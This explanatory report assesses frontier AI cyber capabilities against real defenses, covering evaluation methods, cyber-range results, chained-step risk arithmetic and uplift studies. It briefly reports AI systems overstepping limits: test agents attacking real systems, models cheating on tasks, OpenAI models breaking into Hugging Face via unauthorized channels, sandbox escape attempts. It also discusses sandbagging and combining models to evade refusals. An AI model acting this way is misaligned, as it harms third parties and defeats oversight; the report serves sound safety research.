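# Net assessment of frontier AI capabilities against society's existing defenses

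## What is being compared, and how AI capabilities are tested today

AI developers and some government institutes test new models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, describe the model, but how much harm follows also depends on who uses it and what obstacles that person faces. Military planners have long used the term "net assessment" for the study of opposing sides together. Few published works apply the term to AI. Most of the relevant research uses other terms, such as marginal risk, the offense-defense balance and resilience.

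OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Irregular, a security-testing company that worked with OpenAI, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model averaged 100% success on short, well-defined tasks in network attack simulation and vulnerability research. The risk this score implies depends on the target's defenses. For a company that has left known flaws unpatched and has nobody watching its network, the score is close to a forecast of a break-in if someone uses the model against it with the safeguards off. But Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened systems, and the model solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges against real, current software and hardware, with none solved in the hardest class.

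Many real networks fall between the two. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated one, with stronger security controls than its earlier test networks and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. But the simulation had no security team watching, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. It is not known whether an alert security team would have stopped the models.

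These companies differ in defensive capacity, meaning what defenders can in practice prevent, detect, absorb and repair, as opposed to what they own or have planned. A firm that has bought monitoring software but employs no one to read the alerts has less defensive capacity than you would expect from its budget. An attacker faces these defenses at different steps of a threat pathway, the sequence of steps an actor must complete to cause a specified harm. Completing one step may not be enough to cause that harm. In one of Irregular's findings, GPT-6 Astra discovered a flaw in a common browser and built a working exploit for it, but the test configuration had switched off the browser's sandbox, the layer that confines hostile code. Against an ordinary installation, the attacker would need another exploit to get out of the sandbox.

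A net assessment compares the strengths of two sides over time and in specific scenarios. For the browser flaw, that would mean finding out who holds the exploit, whether they can also escape the sandbox, and how soon the vendor's patch reaches users.

### How an evaluation works

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes the industry's common procedure. The procedure starts with threat modeling, in which developers and domain experts pick a kind of harm and write out how it might come about. For example, they might consider a novice trying to make a biological weapon. If the experts believe that a lack of laboratory skill usually stops such a person, they treat it as a bottleneck, and the evaluators want to know whether the model removes it.

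Evaluators cannot legally or safely test models on real attacks, so they build proxy tasks. In biology, these may be troubleshooting questions that virologists have also answered, or harmless laboratory work that novices attempt with and without the model. In cybersecurity, the usual proxy is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string. A larger proxy is the cyber range, a simulated computer network in which testers try out attacks and defenses.

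The Frontier Model Forum sorts these methods by what they compare. A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model the developer has already judged safe, and takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests the one ability whose absence experts think is holding attackers back, and takes up to a couple of weeks. A threat simulation plays through a substantial part of the scenario from end to end, ideally with a control group. It is the most direct measure, but it is so expensive that the Forum suggests running it periodically for the field as a whole rather than for every release.

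The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may score low because it refused, even if it has the skill. Evaluators therefore use versions with fewer restrictions, better prompts, a larger computing budget, and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it run commands and try again after a failure. AISI also gave its test agents internet access, to mirror the tools an attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that followed. Each restriction that makes a test safer also makes it less like an attacker's working conditions.

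Evaluators mostly score models by counting successes over repeated runs. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model, announced in April 2026, had a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. On The Last Ones, a cyber range with a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours, the model took over the full network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

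The developer then compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which it promises stronger safeguards. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold if it can, without human intervention, develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. This definition depends on a judgment about the defender, because testers can interpret "hardened" differently. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI considered its range results to support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra do not extend to fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible if Zero Energy,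 which follows many best practices but has no one on guard, counts as hardened for one purpose but not the other.

The last step is deciding on safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the model's rules. On OpenAI's own set of these prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers higher risk.

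### From a score to a statement about risk

Nothing in this procedure yields a probability of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, makes the point bluntly: capability evaluations are not direct measures of risk, and they cannot tell a developer whether its safeguards are in proportion to the threat. To get from "73% on expert tasks" to "serious attacks on hospitals are now more likely", one has to accept a chain of further claims:

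1. The proxy task resembles the real one closely enough for success to carry over.
2. The evaluators drew out about as much ability as an attacker would.
3. The model, or the model and its user together, can join the separate skills into a complete threat pathway.
4. The attacker could not have done as well with existing tools. (What the model adds is its marginal risk.)
5. Somebody will try, or the model will try by itself.
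6. The attempt gets past the defenses actually in place.
7. Success causes harm on the scale supposed.

Evaluations mainly provide evidence about the first two claims, and threat simulations provide some evidence about the third and fourth. The fifth concerns behavior rather than ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues, notes that we learn little about when a system will attempt a task by showing that it can complete it.

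Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, make the same complaint in terms of ordinary risk analysis, which identifies hazards and estimates how often they will occur and how bad the consequences will be. They argue that choosing which ability a cyber benchmark tests identifies a hazard, and measuring how reliably the model performs gives part of the frequency estimate. Frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool, which depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them hit many targets at once, needs little expertise, and helps them evade defenses. The consequences depend on which attackers adopt it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who could not attack before.

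Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as a cautionary example. Researchers have repeatedly shown that language models can write convincing fraudulent emails. Yet the FBI's complaint center recorded no notable increase in phishing reports from 2022 to 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group saw a sharp drop in phishing that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. If losing free domains hurts phishers that much, writing the emails was probably never what held them back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow for another explanation, that criminals were slow to adopt the tools.

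They then applied the framework to a case of their own, an attacker who uses a chatbot as an assistant. They wrote 100 technical questions based on known attacker techniques and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests and answered 33% to 55% correctly. The researchers rated the risk as moderate because the help sped up known techniques but did not allow attacks on a new scale or let a complete novice carry out a whole attack.

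That rating is a judgment against a checklist, with no numerical estimate of frequency or consequence, and the models are now old. Cost, one of the listed adoption factors, has since fallen a long way. Constantin gives $168 as the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution of the Zero Energy range. "Moderate" is now badly out of date as a rating of AI in cyber attacks. The framework is less dated, since an analyst using it would look for changes such as cheaper attacks.

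Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss an objection to this, which is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become threatening, so evaluators should test broadly and treat the scores as early warning. An analyst who had ruled out autonomous intrusion in 2024 because no criminal was using it would have missed the important trend. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities, preferably by likely impact. Their reply seems right for deciding where to build defenses, but the objection still holds for deciding what to monitor.

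### Why a score is a lower bound

A pass and a fail are not equally informative. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain why. When a model completes a task, it has the ability to complete it. When it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have used poor prompts, weak tools or too small a budget, and no principled method exists for telling which. Let *p(e)* be the model's success rate under elicitation method *e*. Evaluators see the best result among the methods they tried, and the best among all possible methods can only be equal or higher:

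$$\max_{e \,\in\, \text{tried}} p(e) \;\le\; \max_{e \,\in\, \text{possible}} p(e)$$

The gap can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common type of memory error) in a benchmark. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Mythos Preview's results were also still improving when it reached the end of AISI's computing budget. A later checkpoint of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and solved a second range that the earlier version could not. Safeguards designed to match a measured score are therefore too weak by an unknown amount.

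The bound applies only to ability under the test's conditions, though people often apply it more broadly. AISI's early ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts there may succeed less often, or never, against a company that responds. Scores can also overstate the intended skill if they count shortcuts or forbidden actions as solutions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers an AISI study in which all five models tested used such methods in cyber tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a similar concern about chemical and biological tests. Because these mostly assess individual tools apart from any complete workflow, it is unclear whether they overestimate or underestimate risk.

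Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety organization, still see several uses for evaluations. The abilities that evaluations demonstrate set a minimum for security measures. Evaluations also give regulators and companies a shared set of facts to argue from, and warn the public of what is coming. In principle, they can even rule out misuse risk from a current model, provided the evaluators are better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators could plausibly outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state, and a leak of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would put attackers on almost the same footing as the evaluators. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations would miss important threats.

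They are more pessimistic about prediction and about models that act on their own. Companies hope that milder "precursor" abilities will appear before dangerous ones, but both could arrive together. A misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, might underperform on purpose during testing. It might also use abilities that no human evaluator managed to elicit, whereas misuse depends only on abilities that people can elicit.

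### The case for testing one skill at a time

Evaluators rely heavily on short, isolated tasks partly because they are quick to run. A safety institute may get access to a new model only shortly before release, and *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's testing program, gives those short windows as a reason the institute began with automated tests. Such tests take days and can be rerun whenever the model changes, which matters because a later checkpoint can double a success rate.

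Benchmarks are also used to compare models. Irregular ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same snapshot of the same challenges, so the rise from 34 solved to 86 reflects a difference between the models, not a change in the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index to judge whether Mythos Preview was a real jump. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), however, treats benchmarks of this kind as complementary evidence about different things, with no common scale and no estimate of how likely a real incident is. A rough index may be good enough for tracking a trend, but it would be a poor basis for predicting how many companies will suffer a break-in.

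Single-skill tests can also rule out a threat with little effort. If every route to a harm passes through one difficult step, and the model gives no help with that step, its skill at the other steps adds little risk. This reasoning, called bottleneck assessment, is sound within limits. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways it can fail: experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, new tools may remove it after the test, and an attacker may use one model for ideas and another for implementation when neither would suffice alone.

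Realistic tests also have problems. Constantin says Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. A range also tests only one particular defense. If its designers patch a server or add a guard, new results can't be compared directly with old ones, whereas scores on a fixed set of small tasks remain useful for comparison until models get near 100%. A sensible program needs the small tests to decide when the realistic ones are worth running, which is roughly how the Frontier Model Forum describes current practice.

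### Distance to harm

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a way to evaluate models relative to the attacker. In it, Carter Musheno, an intern in CSIS's technology program, describes a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and its height represents difficulty, not how bad the outcome would be. The ladder is what the actor can use to climb it: expertise, money, materials, access and staff. Most actors already have some of these resources, and AI supplies some of what they lack.

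The same model can therefore be nearly harmless in one person's hands and dangerous in another's. It can explain uranium enrichment to anyone, but it supplies no centrifuges, so a hobbyist stays far below the gate while a state with a civilian nuclear industry may get noticeably closer. On this view an ability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible pathway to harm. Musheno proposes that evaluations establish:

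1. which harm is in question, and what counts as reaching it;
2. who the actor is, and how much of the ladder is already built;
3. which bottleneck the model eases or takes away;
4. how far the attempt becomes faster, larger, more dependable, easier to hide or less reliant on experts;
5. where people still have to step in, and which physical obstacles are left;
6. whether defenders could gain from the same ability.

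A case like Zero Energy illustrates these items. The outcome is the takeover of a company's network, and the actor might be a criminal group with money but few skilled hackers. The bottleneck is skilled labor. The change is in speed and cost, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The remaining defenses are the model's safeguards, which were switched off for the test, and whatever monitoring and response the company has. For the sixth item, the company could use a similar model to find its own weak points first. AISI's test provides good figures for the fourth item, speed and cost, but almost none for the last two, and none for what the group could have done without the model.

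The scheme lists questions for evaluators but doesn't specify how to measure the answers. CSIS reports no trial of it and acknowledges that safe tests cannot fully reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. Comparing defenses to a gate also wrongly implies that they are fixed. Defenders patch systems after an intrusion or screen orders for dangerous genetic material, and attackers adapt in turn. Only the last two items on the list cover defense, although it may determine the outcome.

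Current evaluations fall short of a net assessment in two ways. First, it is hard to predict from single-task scores how well a model will combine skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in two of Irregular's single-task domains, 52% in the third, which tests evasion, and 59% on multi-stage scenarios, and no simple rule predicts the last score from the first three. Second, risk depends on the defender, whom most tests leave out or hold fixed. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy, the hardest range it has built since, still had nobody monitoring it.

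## How separate skills combine into a larger risk

A model can do well on nearly every single task and still fail at most whole attacks. Suppose an actor must complete *n* steps to cause some harm, with a chance *p₁* of completing step 1, *p₂* of completing step 2, and so on. If every step has to succeed, and success at one step does not change the odds at the next, the chance of completing them all is the product:

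$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

To succeed, an actor must complete every step of a threat pathway. With an 80% chance of success at each of ten steps, the actor has about an 11% chance of completing them all. At 95% per step the chance is about 60%, and at 99% it is about 90%. Raising the per-step rate from 95% to 99% therefore increases the actor's chance by half over ten steps, and from about 8% to about 61% over fifty. On a benchmark of single tasks, the same rise looks like the last few points before the test stops being useful.

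Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the ability to complete whole attacks. For a long time a model completes almost no attacks, and then a fairly small further improvement lets it complete most of them. OpenAI reasoned this way in the system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick which of five candidate proteins binds to a target, and it scored 7.6%. OpenAI had set its threshold for concern at 30% because experiments are costly, errors compound across steps, and a real shift in ability probably requires a fairly high success rate at each step.

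### Bottlenecks

The steps in a real pathway are rarely equally hard. If nine steps each have a 95% chance of success and one has a 5% chance, the chance of completing all ten is about 3.2%. Raising the weak step to 50% increases the total tenfold, to about 32%, while raising the nine strong steps to 99% increases it only to 4.6%. Multiplying any step's probability by some factor multiplies the total by the same factor, but the weak step can improve up to twentyfold, far more than a step already at 95%.

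The average score across this chain is 86%. If all ten steps scored 86%, the end-to-end success rate would be 22%, seven times this chain's rate. So an evaluator who reports only the average leaves out the most important number, the score on the worst step.

A defender can use the same arithmetic, since making one step nearly impossible defeats a single attempt by an attacker who is excellent at all the others. The saying often heard in security, that the attacker has to succeed only once and the defender every time, is about repeated attempts.

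### When steps depend on each other

The product is exact if each *p* is the chance of completing a step given that the actor has completed all the earlier ones. Evaluators usually have only average success rates on separate tasks, and multiplying those can give an answer that is too low or too high.

Multiplying the average success rates of an attack's steps gives too low an estimate when the same factor affects every step. For example, if half of all companies run their networks badly, an attacker might succeed at each step 99% of the time against them and 61% of the time against the rest. The average is 80% per step, which suggests that about 11% of ten-step attacks would succeed. The true figure would be about 46%, and almost all the victims would be companies with badly run networks.

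Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps overstates an attacker's overall chance when success at one step makes a later one harder. For example, an intruder who breaks in noisily has completed that step but may have alerted the security team. Alternative routes, however, raise the attacker's chance. If an attacker can try two independent ways past an obstacle, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance of getting past it is 51%.

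Recovery from failure changes the result most. If a model gets one more try at each step it fails, its chance of completing a step rises from 80% to 96%, and its chance of completing all ten steps rises from about 11% to about 66%. Restarting the whole attack once raises the chance of completing all ten to only about 20%. The model's success therefore depends heavily on whether the software around it helps it notice a failure and continue from there.

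### Repeated attempts, detection and cost

Now let *p* be the chance that one whole attempt succeeds. Over *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A 3% success rate per attempt offers little protection if nothing stops the attacker from trying again, because 50 attempts give about a 78% chance of at least one success.

Usually something might. Suppose each failed attempt carries a chance *d* of detection, and detection ends the campaign. Each attempt can then end matters through success, with probability *p*, or through detection, with probability *d*(1 − *p*). The chance that success comes first, however many attempts the attacker makes, is

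$$\frac{p}{p+d(1-p)}$$

An attacker who keeps trying, with a 3% chance of success and a 10% chance of detection on each attempt, has about a 24% chance of succeeding before being detected. With the same model skill but a different defender, that figure would be 76% if the chance of detection were 1%, and 6% if it were 50%.

Attempts may also not be independent. A 3% success rate could mean that attacks on any target succeed about once in 33 tries, or that they always succeed against 3% of targets and never against the rest. In the second case, trying again against the same target wastes money.

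Money is the other limit on repeated attempts. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that evaluators report the expected cost per success, which is the average cost of a run divided by the success rate, or *c*/*p*. Many criminals could afford this cost in two of Irregular's challenges. In one, which involved a misused encryption scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or about $224 per success. In a longer one, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success.

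These are rough estimates. One success in 24 runs would give Irregular's figure of 4.16%. If that is its source, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success anywhere from about $190 to $38,000. Successful runs in that challenge cost $7.15 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing run can continue until it hits the limit. An attacker who abandoned unpromising runs early might therefore pay much less than $965 per success.

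The metric can't be calculated when a model never succeeds. In that case, Irregular suggests that evaluators report how much they spent before stopping, since failure after $10,000 of attempts is very different from failure after $2.

In the model above, the chance of detection doesn't change the cost per success, which stays at *c*/*p* because detection cuts the attacker's spending and successes in the same proportion. Cost per success is the right measure for a gang that can simply move on to another company, but for an intelligence service that wants one particular ministry, the 24% matters far more than the price. Irregular draws the same distinction and recommends the metric for attackers who go after many targets, face few consequences and need only occasional success.

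### Thirty-two steps in a row

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones tests how models handle a full chain of attack steps. It simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. Each run is limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The range's builders deliberately included an attack path, and with no active defenders, the chance of detection is effectively zero.

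The results below come from AISI's original test of Mythos Preview, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are Chinese models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

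| Model | Average progress (of 32 steps) | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | none reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | no figure given | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | no figure given | 6 of 10 |
| Strongest US models as of July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

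If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, three takeovers in ten attempts would imply a success rate of about 96% per step, and six in ten would imply about 98%. A gain of two percentage points per step would then double the number of complete attacks.

The assumption that every step is equally hard does not fit the results very well. A model with a 96% chance at every step would complete about 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview completed 22. For Kimi K3 the same calculation gives 12, but it reached 17. You would expect runs to get further than predicted if a few hard steps later in the chain stop most of them. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Ten runs per model is a small sample, so this is only suggestive.

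AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint could finish the 32-step attack but never finished this one, so the number of steps is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. Because that checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, its attempts revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The later checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

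Single-task scores roughly predicted the order of the models on cyber ranges, but not the size of the gaps between them. The clearest comparison is in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, but on a range called The Last Ones it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5 on the range, and Sonnet 4.5 was not a leading model in cyber even when it came out. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and many narrow tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long operation.

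Narrow tasks had stopped being informative for the strongest models. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also solved the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. On the range, Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. That gap could be due to chance, but nobody could have predicted a gap of any size from near-perfect scores on the narrow tasks.

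A score on a single skill can also understate what a model can do. Across 41 flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest models reached it on 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 still took over the simulated network once, so the takeover presumably did not require that skill.

The open-weight results are harder to dismiss because those models cost less to run. At advertised rates, a full-length run cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If DeepSeek's model finished only one run in 71, each success would cost about the same as one from an $85 model that never failed. Ten failed runs are far too few to rule out a success rate that low.

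### Combining models that are each judged safe

Evaluators usually test one model at a time, but an attacker can combine several. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) measured how much difference this can make, using models that are now long out of date. The study paired capable models that refused harmful requests with weaker open models that complied but lacked skill. In one experiment, the goal was to produce working software with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. Claude did only harmless work, so nothing triggered its refusals.

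The researchers also had single models do every part of the divided job, and for these two models, dividing the job was not enough by itself. Other pairings gained less. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded in 25% of cases alone and in 31% with Claude 3 Opus. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4 did the grading and a model wrote the tasks, but a jump from 3% to 43% is hard to explain as grading error.

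In terms of the chain, an attacker with several models can use the best one for each step:

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \max_{m} \, p_i(m)$$

where *p_i(m)* is the chance that model *m* completes step *i*. Say model A completes the first of two steps 90% of the time and always refuses the second, while model B manages 10% and 90%. Alone they reach 0% and 9%. Together they reach 81%. It follows that a developer's finding that its model is safe can go out of date without any change to the model, because another company has released one that covers the missing step. Jones and colleagues recommend repeating such tests for as long as a model is in use.

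Copies of a single model can also pool their work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 case that combined high capability with misaligned behavior. OpenAI models being tested shared discoveries through unauthorized channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The software around the model

For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for the US government, had 18 American and Chinese models attack a test network. Each model controlled an attacking machine and typed commands one at a time, with no menu of tools or supporting software. The firm's Cyber Weapon Index averages a model's scores for finding flaws in compiled software and for how far it gets through an intrusion. Claude Mythos led with 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. Mythos was the only model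 to take full control of the network from outside without a stolen password.

Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness, which is scaffolding built for intrusions, and Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos. This large effect is believable because retrying each failed step once raised the ten-step chain's chance of success from 11% to 66%. Anthropic likewise finds that the more dangerous attackers it has observed stand out by building software that lets a model link the stages of an attack with little human input.

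The result is less precise than it sounds, because Booz Allen gives no score for Sonnet with the harness. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that the harness closed a 67-point gap. But half of the index measures finding flaws, where Sonnet had scored zero, and Booz Allen does not claim that the harness changed that score. The Next Web also points out a contradiction in the report, which gives all nine frontier models in one test a score of zero on a genuine flaw but then credits Mythos with understanding that flaw well enough to exploit it. Booz Allen has a commercial interest too, since it sells cyber services and its press release for the report (Booz Allen, 2026) introduced a product for defending against autonomous attackers.

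Averaging the two scores is questionable because, as Epoch AI points out, an attacker needs both to find a weakness and to build an exploit for it, and in an average, a high score in one area can hide a low score in the other. Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 both have an overall score of 38. Kimi K3 scored 38 on each half of the index, while Muse Spark scored 20 for finding flaws and 56 for intrusion. Muse Spark reached full control of the network in at least one setting, but Kimi K3 did not.

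By late October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in the lead and three models at what the firm calls autonomous frontier capability. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks, but Booz Allen found that models that refuse attacks still help find software flaws. GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers unmonitored by a provider, scored 70 for intrusion, while the highest US score was 86. An attacker could in principle use a model that refuses attacks to find a flaw and one like GLM-5.3-Flash to exploit it, much as in the 2024 experiment, though Booz Allen reports no test of such a pair.

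### Testing the whole attack

If evaluators run the whole attack, they measure the combined result directly, including every dependence between the steps, and arguably don't need to multiply separate scores. Testing is already moving that way. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* describes a shift from staged, isolated challenges toward longer operations in realistic environments, and OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold refers in part to automating operations from end to end. For judging whether a given model can take over a network like The Last Ones by itself, ten runs on the range are better evidence than any product of narrow scores.

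A cyber range tests only part of an attack. The Last Ones, for example, starts with the intruder already inside the network and ends when the intruder controls it, before any ransom demand or hospital shutdown. Suppose, for illustration, that a gang has a 20% chance of getting in, a 60% chance of then taking over the network, and a 50% chance of using that control to cause the harm it wants. Its chance of completing the whole attack is 6%, a tenth of the 60% the range would measure. Active defenders would lower that chance further, and ranges that include them are only beginning to appear.

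Other omissions make the range result too low. A real attacker may have a better harness, a second model or skilled people. A model that stalls after step 11 has failed the test of autonomy, but it may still save a skilled hacker most of a working day if the hacker does step 12 by hand and then gives control back.

Small samples are a bigger problem in tests of whole attacks, because each run is expensive and evaluators make few of them. A model with a true success rate of 26% would have about a 5% chance of failing ten runs in a row. Its published score would then be zero, even though 26% is a high success rate when an attacker can try repeatedly.

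Evaluators sometimes cannot run a realistic test of the whole task. In biology, they have to use proxies for parts of the attack. In cyber, the attacks by AISI's test agents on real systems have made at least one developer more cautious. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of the UK's pre-release testing and paused some external cyber evaluations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. David Slater, co-founder of the AI security-testing company Armadin, told Axios that models' attempts to escape isolated environments make them harder to evaluate there. He thinks the field is still "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

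A single pass or fail also gives a defender little to act on. When Mythos Preview first failed on Cooling Tower, the useful information was where it stopped. A company that took the failure as proof that its industrial controls were safe would have been wrong. Evaluators could learn more from the same range by restarting the model just past the step where it stalled. They could then estimate the probability that it completes each later step once the earlier ones are done, which the product formula uses, and see how much an attacker gains from help at a single step.

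## Compared with what: baselines, spread and time to adapt

A model that helps an attacker through a difficult step adds little risk if a search engine would have helped just as much. The quantity to measure is uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Marginal risk is a broader concept, the risk a model adds given existing tools and defenses. For instance, a chatbot can give a criminal a lot of uplift in writing scam emails but add almost no risk if frozen bank accounts, rather than the quality of the emails, limit how much the criminal can steal.

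### Measuring uplift with people

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, set out how to measure uplift in experiments with human participants. They want three groups. In one, people attempt a task without AI but with web search, documentation and other ordinary tools, because a control group with nothing at all would make any model look dangerous. In another, the model works alone. In the third, people work with the model. Their main measure is a ratio:

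$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people alone}}$$

They also propose a synergy ratio, which divides the performance of people with the model by that of people alone or the model alone, whichever is higher. Suppose 10% of people succeed alone, the model succeeds 60% of the time alone, and people with the model succeed 50% of the time. The uplift ratio is 5, but the synergy ratio is only 0.83. Human involvement lowers the model's success rate, so an attacker would do better to let it run by itself. Researchers would miss this if they didn't also test the model alone.

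When nobody succeeds unaided, the uplift ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small study this could be a false alarm, because ten failures out of ten do not prove that the true success rate is zero. They also like the ratio because it has no units, so researchers can compare studies that measured different things. That works for success rates, but less well for quality scores, because the ratio changes if the same number of points is added to every score. If people score 20 points alone and 40 with the model, the ratio is 2, but adding ten points to both scores lowers it to 1.67.

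A ratio also doesn't show how much harm is at stake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing an attack from 0.1% to 1%, and an expert's from 40% to 60%. The uplift ratios are 10 and 1.5. If 100 novices and 10 experts try, the model adds about one successful attack by novices and two by experts. If 1,000 novices try, it adds about nine successful attacks by novices. The added harm therefore depends on how many people try, which uplift experiments cannot measure.

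Vaccaro and colleagues think existing uplift studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have too few participants, lack control groups or use inconsistent methods. They argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so a study should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, for example a fivefold uplift. Detecting a fivefold uplift with that probability takes about 80 people per group if 5% succeed unaided, and about 470 per group if only 1% do, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Few sponsors would pay for 940 novices to spend weeks in a biology laboratory. When a smaller study finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues want the researchers to test whether the effect lies within limits they set beforehand, rather than report the null result as evidence of safety.

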